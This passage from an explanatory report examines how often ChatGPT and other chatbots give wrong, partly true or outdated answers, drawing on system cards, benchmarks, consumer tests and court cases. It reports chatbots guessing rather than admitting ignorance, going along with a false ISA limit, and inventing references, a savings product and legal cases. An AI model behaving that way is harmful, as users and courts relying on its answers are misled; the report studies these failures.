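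OpenAI's results for GPT-5 Thinking also changed between the two cards, though the model was nominally the same. In August 2025, 4.5% of its claims were wrong and 4.8% of its answers had a major error. In December, by aigazine's figures, the claim-level rate fell to 1.1% while the answer-level rate rose to 7.3%. OpenAI does update models after launch, but an update alone is unlikely to move the two rates so far in opposite directions. The prompts, the way the grader counted claims or the definition of a major error probably changed too. GPT-5's 4.5% in the August card is therefore not comparable with GPT-5.2's 0.8% in the December card, and the two figures don't show that errors fell by more than 80% in four months.

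### What search changes

OpenAI's December 2025 tests allow a comparison of the same models with and without web search. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that cites the news site Mashable, gives average hallucination rates of 16.8%, 12.7% and 10.9% for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 Thinking. These are almost certainly shares of answers with an error when browsing was off, since the figure for GPT-5.1 is the same as the one on OpenAI's launch page. Together with aigazine's figures they give this picture:

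| Model | Wrong claims, with search | Flawed answers, with search | Flawed answers, without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% | 10.9% |

Search cut the share of flawed answers by 57% for GPT-5, 31% for GPT-5.1 and 47% for GPT-5.2. It is probably the most effective remedy an ordinary user controls, but roughly one in 17 of GPT-5.2's answers still contained an error with search on.

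Newer models were not always more accurate. GPT-5.1 made fewer errors than GPT-5 when answering from memory but more when using search, which fits the earlier point that finding a source and using it well are separate skills. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the share of flawed answers fell from 8.8% to 6.1% with search but only from 12.7% to 12.0% without it, according to the launch page. Better use of search therefore probably contributed more to the improvement than better memory.

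OpenAI described this gain on its launch page as a 30% reduction in answers with errors compared with GPT-5.1. In the system card, published the same day, it said GPT-5.2 Thinking performed "on par with" its predecessors "(or slightly better)". Both descriptions are fair, because the share of answers with errors fell from 8.8% to 6.1%, which is a relative drop of about 30% but an absolute drop of fewer than three answers in a hundred.

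OpenAI also used a classifier to pick out prompts in five areas: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events and news. With browsing on, OpenAI reports a hallucination rate below 1% in each. OpenAI's earlier use of the term suggests that this is the share of claims that are wrong, rather than the share of answers with a wrong claim. If so, a rate of 1% would mean a wrong claim in about 7% of answers, assuming 7.5 claims per answer and independent errors. One wrong claim may well be enough to make the answer to a tax question wrong.

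These tests may understate how often ChatGPT is wrong. One reason is that the launch-page figures come from models running at maximum reasoning effort, in a research environment that can produce slightly different output from ChatGPT. Most people don't use ChatGPT at that setting. When OpenAI tested the safety of a later model, it chose the lowest reasoning settings to cover "the vast majority of usage". The August 2025 results, in which gpt-5-main made more than twice as many errors as gpt-5-thinking, suggest that the difference in reasoning affects accuracy.

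The measured benefit of search may also be somewhat too large because the grader checks search-backed answers against the same web that the model searched. If a false statement appears on many pages, the model may copy it and the grader may then confirm it. A memory-only answer benefits less from this. The effect is unlikely to explain most of a 47% reduction, because many factual errors are the kind that any decent page would correct.

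### Why rates on hard prompts are not everyday rates

By 2026 OpenAI was testing ChatGPT's models on prompts it had chosen for their difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August 2026 update, describes three sets:

- **Factuality-heavy prompts** represent ChatGPT conversations in which facts matter a great deal.
- **User-flagged failures** are anonymized conversations that users of earlier models had reported as containing factual errors.
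- **High-stakes prompts** are difficult questions about medicine, law and finance.

As before, a grading model with web access checks for errors, and OpenAI reports both claim-level and response-level error rates. An answer now counts as flawed if it contains any factual error, major or minor, which is a stricter definition than in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI doesn't say in its description of the test whether the models could search.

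GPT-5.6 Sol, the version for paying users, had error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets of prompts. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the version for free users, the error rate fell by over 60% on high-stakes prompts but only by about 30% on the other two sets. So on ordinary factual questions, such as one about a historical battle, the update probably reduced errors about twice as much for paying users as for free users.

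OpenAI's internal tests found that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged, according to a Verge article that techyes reposted. Together with the comparison between GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol, these results suggest that errors fell by about 81% on high-stakes prompts and 75% on flagged conversations from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.6 Sol. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the tests and GPT-5.5 Instant stayed the same between the two comparisons, and OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in June.

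A relative reduction also doesn't show how many errors remain. A 60% reduction could mean that the error rate fell from 50% to 20%, or from 5% to 2%.

OpenAI warns that even the absolute rates in these tests "do not reflect production prevalence", meaning how often errors occur in everyday use. The everyday rate could be much lower. Suppose, for example, that one in ten factual questions is as hard as those in the test, and that 30% of answers to these hard questions contain an error, compared with 2% of answers to the rest. The overall error rate would be 4.8%, less than a sixth of the rate on the hard questions.

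The warning applies less to someone who uses ChatGPT in place of an encyclopedia. Everyday use includes writing birthday messages and fixing spreadsheets, which may involve few factual claims. Conversations made up mainly of factual questions are more like those in the factuality-heavy set, and the high-stakes results are more relevant to someone with a difficult legal problem.

The user-flagged set needs the most caution. Its prompts come from conversations in which older models failed, so a newer model can do better on them just by having different weaknesses. Even the older models would do better on a second try, because ChatGPT picks its words partly at random. If a model gets a question wrong one time in five, that question can end up in the set even though the model would usually answer it correctly. Users can also flag only the errors they notice. The set will rarely include a plausible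 wrong date in an answer about a little-known composer, although errors of that kind are the most likely to mislead someone.

OpenAI kept this category for its next generation of models. Its system card for the October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has separate sections on hallucinations and on cases flagged by users. A month earlier, in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, OpenAI had called the factual performance of GPT-6 Astra, the largest model in the family, state of the art and said the two smaller models benefited from the same advances.

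### Models that know more and still guess

Independent results for OpenAI's models are less flattering. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions on a broad range of topics. It reports accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, separately from a hallucination rate, which measures how often the model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. If $W$ is the share of questions answered wrongly and $A$ the share on which the model abstains, the hallucination rate is essentially

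$$h=\frac{W}{W+A}$$

This rate is the same measure as the last column of the SimpleQA table above. It leaves out the questions the model gets right, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of answers are false.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra came second in accuracy, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. But Astra's hallucination rate was 59% and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol's was 55%, both at maximum reasoning effort. When these models lacked the right answer, they gave a wrong one more often than they abstained.

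Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, by contrast, had the lowest hallucination rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026). Voss writes that the model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time", but this overstates the problem because the 4.2% applies only to questions the model didn't get right. Since Carbon got at least 45% of the questions right, it answered at most 2.3% of all questions wrongly.

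The same reasoning gives an upper limit for GPT-6.2 Astra. It was more accurate than Carbon, so it also got at least 45% of the questions right, and 59% of the remaining 55% is 32%. Astra may therefore have answered up to about a third of the questions wrongly, or fewer if its accuracy was well above 45%.

Carbon's result shows that a model can answer many questions correctly and still decline to guess at the rest. Declining may have lost it some right answers, as Yona and colleagues would expect, since Astra guessed far more often and also got more questions right. But a benchmark can't show how many of Astra's extra right answers were lucky guesses rather than facts it had learned and Carbon hadn't.

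OpenAI's earlier models guessed even more. The June 2026 blog post *Bigger models are not the way* lists AA-Omniscience hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The post concludes that GPT-5.5 hallucinates three times as much as GLM-5.2. But these rates cover only the questions each model failed to get right, so the ratio may not hold for all questions. If GPT-5.5 got 60% of questions right and GLM-5.2 got 20%, GPT-5.5 would answer 34% of all questions wrongly and GLM-5.2 22%, a ratio of about 1.5.

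The post also attributes the guessing to training on large amounts of factual text, which it says teaches a model to always give an answer. Carbon is a counterexample, or at least shows that later training can undo the habit.

The fall from 86% for GPT-5.5 to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra looks like progress, but Artificial Analysis had moved to version 1.1 of the benchmark by November, and the June figures may come from an earlier version. However, 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), a Chinese article on the launch, lists a rising hallucination rate among developers' complaints about GPT-6.2. The article appeared within hours of the release, so these were first impressions, and developers' work differs from looking up facts.

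The 59% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is harder to interpret for ChatGPT, because the benchmark measures what a model does when it doesn't know something, and in ChatGPT the model can search instead of guessing or abstaining. Realistic questions also exceed a model's knowledge less often than benchmark questions do. Even without search, GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers to 88% of OpenAI's ChatGPT prompts had no detected errors.

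ChatGPT's tendency to guess matters most when it answers an obscure question from memory, or when it searches and finds nothing useful. If GPT-6.2 behaves in these cases as it does on the benchmark, a user who asks something it can't answer correctly is more likely to get a wrong answer than an "I don't know".

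## Partial truths: answers that are incomplete, outdated or inconsistent

In September 2025 the British consumer organization Which? asked ChatGPT how to invest "my £25k annual ISA allowance". An ISA is a tax-free savings or investment account, and the most a person could legally pay in each year was £20,000. Which? had used the wrong figure on purpose, but ChatGPT did not correct it and gave advice on investing the £25,000. Someone who followed that advice could have broken the tax authority's rules, even if the advice was otherwise sound.

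A checker who looked only for false statements might have accepted that answer. Partial truths come in four kinds, and a test that detects one kind can miss another.

### Four ways to be partly right

Some answers mix true and false statements. Before the 2024 UK election, a chatbot gave the threshold for declaring political donations as "typically £7,500 to parties and £1,500 to individual candidates". The figure for candidates was right, but the one for parties had risen to £11,180 in November 2023, according to the Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election*. Such mixtures were common in early versions of ChatGPT. In a 2023 test, Zuccon and colleagues judged 37.5% of ChatGPT's answers partly correct.

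Other answers contain true statements but leave out a condition. When Which? asked about slow broadband, ChatGPT didn't mention that some providers haven't signed the voluntary speed code of Ofcom, the British communications regulator. Only customers whose provider has signed the code can use it to leave a contract without penalty if they don't get the promised speed.

ChatGPT's answer to "Do I need travel insurance?" falls between incomplete and false. It said insurance was mandatory for visits to the Schengen states, the European countries that have abolished border checks between them. That is true for people who need a visa, but the person asking was a UK resident and didn't need one. Adding "if you need a visa" would have made the statement correct.

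An answer can also state something that is no longer true. In a later test by Which?, ChatGPT told a user who wanted to trace a lost pension to contact the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. The donation threshold for parties was also out of date, so one answer can be two kinds of partial truth.

Finally, ChatGPT may answer the same question differently on different days. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, named its October 2026 report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, after this problem. One of the chatbots it tested stopped giving a coherent answer. Each answer may look fine by itself, but if two contradict each other and the facts haven't changed, at least one is wrong.

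### What claim-by-claim scoring misses

Many of the error rates reported so far come from grading each claim separately. This works well when an answer mixes true and false claims, because the grader can mark the £7,500 figure false and the £1,500 figure true. But graders can check only the claims an answer makes. If GPT-5.2 Thinking explains broadband rights without mentioning that some providers are outside the code, the omission doesn't count towards its claim-level error rate of 0.8%.

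A grader could catch omissions by comparing each answer with a list of facts it ought to contain. CitizenQuery-UK, a benchmark from the British research organization the Open Data Institute (ODI) and several American partners, comes close to this. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) collected 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the UK government's website. They had a language model write questions about benefits, tax, immigration and other public services in the style of real Reddit posts, with an expected answer for each. The result was 22,066 question-and-answer pairs.

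A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, does the grading. It splits the tested model's answer into $\hat K$ claims and counts how many of them, $S$, the expected answer supports. If the expected answer contains $K$ facts, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{S}{\hat K},\qquad \text{recall}=\min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right)$$

and the score is the harmonic mean of the two, $2PR/(P+R)$, which runs from 0 to 1.

Recall normally means the share of expected facts that an answer covers. Majithia and colleagues count supported claims instead of covered facts, and several claims can rest on the same fact. Suppose the expected answer about broadband contains five facts, including that some providers haven't signed the code. A model makes six claims, all supported by the other four facts. Precision is 6/6 and recall is 6/5, capped at 1, so the answer gets a perfect score even though it omits the fact that determines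 whether the reader can leave the contract.

If recall counted the facts covered, it would be 4/5 and the score would be 0.89. Even then the penalty would be mild, because the measure gives a decisive condition the same weight as any other fact.

The expected answer may also lack the condition. A gov.uk page often sets out different rules for different readers, such as people under 18 or people who aren't British citizens. Majithia and colleagues chose not to grade answers directly against these pages, because the grader would have to work out which rules apply to the person asking. The model that wrote the expected answers had to select the rules instead, and the benchmark can't detect any condition that model left out. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs.

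The expected answers stay fixed while gov.uk changes, so the grader could mark an up-to-date answer wrong and an outdated one right. Majithia and colleagues therefore plan regular updates.

They tested the ChatGPT models on 500 questions each, and left search-backed answers for future work. These are the results when the models saw no example answers, with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had the highest mean score, for comparison:

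| Model | Mean score | Median score | Standard deviation | Claims beyond the number of expected facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 7.5 |
| o3 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 14.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 16.6 |

GPT-5.2's typical answer scored higher than Claude's, but its average was lower, so it must have had more very bad scores. Its mean and standard deviation are almost exactly what they would be if one answer in seven scored zero and the rest scored about 0.95. A zero means that the grader found support for none of the answer's claims. Majithia and colleagues interpret the spread as unpredictable failure by the models. They may be right, but it would be surprising if GPT-5.2 got everything wrong in so many answers about public services, and some of the zeros may be grading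 failures.

The high scores look doubtful as well. A median of 0.96 means the grader accepted more than 91% of the claims in a typical GPT-5.2 answer. But these answers contained on average 14 more claims than there were facts in the expected answers, which were only about 500 characters long. The grader probably accepted some claims that the expected answers didn't support. Majithia and colleagues report only minor differences between the grader's judgments and people's, based on a check of 100 outputs from several stages of the process.

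The benchmark is therefore weak evidence on how often ChatGPT leaves out a condition. It also doesn't show clear progress. The mean score rose by 0.024 from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, and with 500 questions and scores this spread out, the increase could be due to chance.

The models almost never decline to answer. The abstention detector flagged one in 500 of GPT-5.2's answers, which is lower than the rate at which it wrongly flags ordinary answers, roughly one in 150.

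The Open Data Institute's announcement of the results describes an error by GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that OpenAI publishes for others to run and that ChatGPT does not use. The error is easy to mistake for ChatGPT's because the ODI calls the model "Chat GPT-OSS-20B". The model gave wrong conditions for Guardian's Allowance, a benefit for people raising a child whose parents have died. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* repeated the example, using a similar name for the model.

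### Consumer questions

Which? used human experts instead of an automatic grader. In September 2025 it asked six AI tools 40 common questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights, from a UK location and with a clean browser each time. Its experts, including staff from its money and legal helplines, rated 228 answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which includes warning users to seek professional advice.

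ChatGPT scored 64%, ahead of only Meta AI at 55%. Perplexity came first with 71%. These are average marks across the five criteria, so ChatGPT's score doesn't mean 36% of its answers were wrong. GPT-5 was the default model at the time. ChatGPT cited Reddit in its answer on vaping, so it probably searched the web for at least some questions. OpenAI responded to the results by recommending that users select the search tool.

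Experts can notice what an answer leaves out. In *Can you trust AI?*, a fuller account of the test, Laughlin lists incomplete advice as a recurring fault of all the tools. On legal questions in particular, they often overlooked that rules can differ between parts of the UK. It was possible to catch the planted ISA error, since Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity all corrected it. Meta AI and Perplexity also suggested what to do with the other £5,000.

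The later test put 15 personal finance questions to the free versions of five tools. The article is undated, but OpenAI's reply mentions GPT-5.5, which places it in 2026. ChatGPT scored 60% overall and 58% for accuracy, tying with Perplexity for lowest on both. Gemini had the highest accuracy score, at 67%.

The tools did best on simple questions with answers that are easy to find online, such as the value of the state pension. They had more trouble when the right answer depended on who was asking. When Which? asked how much it could borrow for a mortgage, ChatGPT sensibly requested the user's salary and deposit. But when asked about travel insurance for people with existing medical conditions, it didn't establish which country the user lived in. It cited American websites for a look-back period of 60 to 180 days, whereas UK insurers generally want to know about at least the past two to five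 years.

The individual errors are better evidence than the scores. Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample, which is a fair criticism of the ranking. A single answer can move a tool's overall score by up to 6.7 points, more than the gap between ChatGPT and second-placed Copilot. The change from 64% to 60% also does not show that ChatGPT got worse, because Which? used different questions and criteria.

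OpenAI replied that when it ran its own tests with search on, ChatGPT's results differed from those Which? described. The search setting may explain the difference, or ChatGPT may have answered differently the second time. Asking each question once can't separate these explanations.

### The same question every day

Full Fact's Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark is designed to separate them. For the first report, its fact-checkers and data scientists spent ten weeks asking several leading chatbots the same questions every day. They then annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact used five criteria:

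- **Factuality:** whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- **Transparency:** whether the chatbot names good sources, admits uncertainty and separates fact from opinion.
- **Timeliness:** whether the information is current, and whether the chatbot recognizes when its knowledge may be out of date.
- **Consistency:** whether the answer stays materially the same over time and when the wording of the question changes.
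- **Civic responsibility:** whether answers on democratically important questions are balanced and avoid amplifying misinformation.

Timeliness and consistency need separate scores because they can conflict. A chatbot that gives the same figure every day for ten weeks is consistent, but if the government changes the figure in week five, about half of the chatbot's answers are outdated. A changed answer is a fault only if neither the facts nor the evidence for them changed.

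The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately and reliably, and none repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive civic questions. This was a better result than in an earlier trial, for which Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports dozens of major errors about false claims.

The weaknesses were mostly partial truths. Chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or did not account for a change in a policy or figure. Full Fact considers this serious when people's rights or entitlements are at stake.

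Several models also gave one answer for the whole UK when England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules. Which? had found the same fault a year earlier, and the ODI gives the example of Qwen3-32B, which told a pregnant woman that a maternity grant was available in Scotland when it wasn't. The three organizations used different questions and methods, which suggests the weakness is general. Full Fact describes these results for the chatbots as a group, so they don't give an error rate for ChatGPT.

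Clear failures of consistency occurred in only a handful of cases. Full Fact examined only 22 questions, which makes this result less reassuring, but daily testing is a demanding check. If a chatbot has a 97% chance of answering a question correctly each day, independently of the other days, its chance of getting through 70 days without a mistake is $0.97^{70}$, or about 12%. Someone who asks only once faces a 3% risk of a wrong answer and cannot tell that the answer would have been different on another day.

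In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 85.8%. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this stricter measure, with 92.4%.

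Most of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so the gap could be quite different for factual questions in text. But ChatGPT's partly random choice of words affects those answers too, and a search may return different pages on another day. Asking twice can reveal an unstable answer, but not an error that ChatGPT repeats every time.

### Are partial truths worse than plain errors?

The argument for this view is that partial truths are harder to notice. A reader who doubts a date can look it up, but will notice a missing condition only if they already suspect there is one. Someone who already knew that the broadband code was voluntary might not have needed to ask ChatGPT about it.

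This argument is strongest when an answer leaves out a condition. Users may discover that a fact is outdated as soon as they act on it, for example by trying to call the Pensions Advisory Service. But a user told that Schengen visitors must have insurance may never discover the error, because they can buy a policy without running into any problem.

The same example shows that an error can be hard to notice and still do little harm. The traveler loses the price of a policy, which may be worth having anyway. The ISA answer could have done more damage because it involved £5,000 above a legal limit. Plain errors also vary in how much harm they do. In the later Which? test, ChatGPT invented a savings product, but a customer who tried to open the account would have quickly found out that it didn't exist. The harm from a partial truth or a plain error depends on what the reader does with the answer.

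There is little direct evidence on whether people notice partial truths. Which?, the ODI and Full Fact had experts or a model judge the answers, and didn't measure whether ordinary readers would have spotted the faults. Which? did measure trust, in a survey of 4,189 UK adults in September 2025. About half (51%) used AI to search the web for information, and 47% of those users trusted the results to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, as did 65% of frequent users. About a third of all respondents (34%) believed that AI draws on authoritative sources.

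Trust at that level suggests that many readers won't check an answer, whether it is plainly wrong or only partly true. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, quoted by Computer Weekly, found that people tend to follow wrong advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of error or think the system's judgment is better than their own. This finding also applies to both kinds of answer. If overlooked signs are the main problem, an answer that leaves out a condition should be especially dangerous, because nothing in the text shows that the condition is missing. That is an inference the report did not test.

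Longer answers can supply missing conditions but can also make them hard to find. The ODI warns that very wordy answers can overwhelm people with unrelated information, and Computer Weekly describes long responses in which key facts were buried. A condition that appears in the fourteenth extra claim may help the user little more than one left out. ChatGPT can avoid both problems by asking the user a question first, as it did about the mortgage, when it detects that the answer depends on the person's circumstances.

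*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) is evidence that people also learn from chatbots despite these faults. If partial truths regularly left people with false beliefs, chatbot users should have learned less than people who searched for themselves. The result is a good reason not to assume that partial truths make ChatGPT worse than a search engine overall. It is weaker evidence about answers that omit a condition, because a knowledge test can detect the omission only if it includes a question about that condition.

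## References that do not exist

Readers can check a doubtful answer by looking up its sources, but only if the sources exist. In early tests of GPT-3.5, most of the references ChatGPT gave did not exist. Later versions invent fewer references but still get many details of real publications wrong. Invented references, from ChatGPT and other chatbots, have since turned up in more than 2,000 court cases and in a large number of research papers.

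### ChatGPT on growing crops

Zuccon, Koopman and Shaik (2023), in *ChatGPT Hallucinates when Attributing Answers*, asked ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 and answering from memory, 160 questions about agriculture. The questions and their correct answers came from an existing collection, for which agricultural scientists and crop growers had written the questions. Each prompt asked ChatGPT for evidence, such as research articles or Wikipedia pages, with full publication details. Three computer scientists tried to find every reference, and an agricultural scientist then checked their work and judged the answers.

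She found 13.1% of the answers fully correct, 37.5% partly correct and 49.4% wrong. Some of the wrong answers could have cost a grower money. When asked which herbicides are effective against sowthistle, a common weed, ChatGPT listed 2,4-D, dicamba and glyphosate. Sowthistle is resistant to 2,4-D and glyphosate, and in parts of Australia also to dicamba.

ChatGPT supplied 450 references, and 385 of them (86%) did not exist. Wikipedia pages made up 85% of the references that did exist. Only 14 answers came without references, often because ChatGPT said it didn't know the answer.

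Even the references that existed often failed to support ChatGPT's answers. Zuccon and colleagues counted 65 real references and judged whether 50 of them supported what ChatGPT said. Five gave full support, six partial support and 39 none. So only about 1% of the 450 references are known to have existed and fully supported the answer. If all 15 unjudged references had also fully supported the answers, the share would be about 4%.

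Five of ChatGPT's answers had a fully supporting reference, but three of them were wrong and the other two were only partly right. One of these answers cited a real journal article with excellent evidence on how phosphorus affects carbon in pasture soil, but didn't address phosphorus at all.

### How a fake reference comes together

The fake references cited articles that did not exist, but they were hard to recognize because most of their other details were real. The journals existed and were often among the best in the field. The volume and issue usually existed and matched the year. The page numbers fell within that issue, though they often didn't match where any article began or ended. Many of the listed authors were real researchers, but not always in agriculture, and some were prominent medical scientists.

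A model that predicts one token at a time can produce all of this without having learned about any particular article. A question about crops makes the names of a few leading journals likely. Once the model has written a journal and a year, the year often nearly determines the volume number, because many journals publish one volume a year. If a journal's first volume appeared in 1950, volume 70 appeared in 2019, and a model that has learned this pattern can give the right volume for an article nobody wrote. A title built from the key words of the question will also sound plausible. Each part fits the ones before it, but nothing ensures that they all come from one publication.

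The title is the hardest part of a reference to get right. A journal's name appears in every reference to every article it has published, while the exact title of one article may appear in only a few of the texts a model learned from. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) found the same pattern in essays on other subjects. Only 2% of the fabricated articles were attributed to a journal that didn't exist. Book chapters were different, since the book has an unusual title of its own. Four of GPT-3.5's seven fabricated chapters were in books that didn't exist.

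Wikipedia titles are much easier to guess. A page's title is normally the plain name of its subject, as a published style guide recommends, and the web address follows from the title. Many of ChatGPT's other addresses also looked right, with the correct website and even the correct first part of the path, but Zuccon and colleagues found that only 34 of all the addresses it gave existed, most of them for Wikipedia pages.

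The Wikipedia pages may also have supported the answer so rarely because ChatGPT guessed them from the subject. A page on a general subject often won't contain the specific claim. For example, ChatGPT said that high soil pH can reduce grain yields and cited a page that explained soil pH in detail but gave no direct evidence about yields.

ChatGPT can reproduce a title by prediction alone if the title appears often enough in its training texts, because the exact words become the most likely continuation. Walters and Wilder are therefore probably mistaken when they suggest that pure prediction would make every reference wrong, and that ChatGPT may instead try to recognize references in those texts and copy them exactly.

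A later experiment supports the simpler explanation. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references without web search. When the prompt specified "recent and influential" works, 74.1% of the references failed a check against three scholarly databases, compared with 55.0% for "seminal and foundational" works. Both figures are well above the experiment's overall average of about 42%, so they probably cover only some of the prompts. But all ten models did worse on recent works, which have had less time to be cited.

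### Fewer inventions, many wrong details

A reference to a real article with the wrong page number is a nuisance, but a reader can usually still find the article. Studies that count it as a failure will report a much higher error rate than studies that count only fabricated references. The table gives both kinds of error as shares of all references:

| Study | Version and date | Web search | References | Fabricated | Real, with wrong details | Correct |
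|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuccon and colleagues | GPT-3.5, 2023 | No | 450 | 86% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5, April 2023 | No | 222 | 55% | 20% | 26% |
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-4, April 2023 | No | 414 | 18% | 20% | 62% |
| Linardon and colleagues | GPT-4o, June 2025 | Not stated | 176 | 20% | 36% | 44% |

Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short papers on the same 42 topics, such as Brexit's effects on the British economy and the original purpose of Stonehenge. GPT-3.5 invented fewer references than it did for questions about crops, probably in part because these were broad subjects that first-year students write about. The share of fabricated references was two thirds lower for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5.

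In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) at Deakin University in Australia asked GPT-4o for two literature reviews on each of three mental disorders, one general and one on digital treatments. Of the 176 references, 35 were fabricated, 64 were real but had errors and 77 were correct, so 56% were fabricated or flawed. The paper's conclusion gives this as "nearly two-thirds", probably because its discussion section swaps the numbers of flawed and correct references.

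The larger share of wrong details doesn't mean that GPT-4o was worse than GPT-4, because the two studies counted errors differently. Linardon and colleagues checked each reference's DOI, a permanent number that identifies a publication online, and this was the detail GPT-4o most often got wrong. Walters and Wilder did not count DOI errors.

GPT-4o fabricated far more references on less familiar topics. The rate was 6% for major depression, a heavily researched condition, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for the less well-known body dysmorphic disorder. Depression had the lowest rate in both the general and the specialized reviews. The specialized review had a higher rate than the general one for binge eating disorder (46% against 17%) but a lower rate for body dysmorphic disorder (24% against 32%). The researchers ran each prompt only once, so one unusually bad review could account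 for much of the difference in any of these comparisons.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* gives a far worse figure for the same model.

That 2026 paper cites a test in which GPT-4o generated 274,000 references for 10,000 papers from many disciplines, and only 40% to 50% of them existed. GPT-4o's fabrication rate was 6% in depression research and as much as 60% in that test, so no single rate describes the model.

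Naser's experiment includes newer models, which he accessed through the API. Under a strict matching rule, 45.3% of GPT-4o-mini's references failed, compared with 11.4% for its successor GPT-5-mini. But many of the failures were real works with some details wrong. Under a looser rule that accepts most of these, the rates were 16.7% and 9.3%. Much of the improvement therefore came from getting details right, while outright invention fell less. GPT-5-mini also gave fewer than half as many references for the same prompts, which may have helped it avoid doubtful ones.

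Fake references tend to change from one attempt to the next, as one would expect if the model assembles them partly by chance. Naser could match 28.6% of references to a real work when a model gave them in only one of three attempts, and 88.9% when it gave them at least twice. Repeating a question is therefore a useful first check, though about one in nine of the repeated references still could not be matched.

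### What search changes

When ChatGPT searches the web, it can copy a reference from a page instead of writing one from memory. In *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots*, Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of ChatGPT with three of Google's Gemini, all from 2024 or 2025. They asked for references to guidelines on 25 ear, nose and throat topics, repeated the questions on three consecutive days, and checked all 1,947 references.

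ChatGPT-4.1 with search did best, but only 51% of its references were accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 41%. The two versions with search beat the four without it.

A reference could fail because of one wrong digit or a missing detail, so ChatGPT did not invent all of the other 49%. Between 1% and 22% of ChatGPT's references were wholly false, depending on the version and the day, as were between 0% and 26% of Gemini's.

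Some of the errors look like careless copying. The chatbots added authors who seemed to come from other works listed on the same page, or gave a DOI that was wrong only in its last digit and so led to a different paper. Of the 33 DOIs that GPT-4o attached to fabricated references in the Deakin study, 21 also led to real but unrelated articles. A working link therefore doesn't prove that the cited work exists, and a reader has to compare the title as well.

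People also make mistakes in references. *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* (Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which 4% to 48% of the references in peer-reviewed papers were inaccurate, so a chatbot's wrong page numbers are not remarkable. The serious difference is that ChatGPT also made up references, 47% of them in the paper's own test.

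### Invented cases in court

The parts of a court citation are just as easy to combine: the names of two parties, a volume and page of a law report, a court and a year. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up.

Lawyers do not always stop citing fake cases after being caught. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a foreclosure case that the lender had won in the lower court. The borrower asked the court to set the result aside, claiming new evidence and fraud, and appealed when it refused. His lawyer cited six nonexistent cases in the opening brief, and the lender's lawyer noticed. In response, the borrower's side cited more fake cases and attributed the missing ones to citation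 or formatting errors. In the reply brief, they admitted "a serious error" but cited still more fake cases. By the end, the appeal papers included 23 fake citations. The appeals court upheld every order the borrower had challenged.

In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised to stop citing made-up cases and then, according to one justice, did it again in the next sentence. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that at least one other lawyer was sanctioned that week for continuing after a warning.

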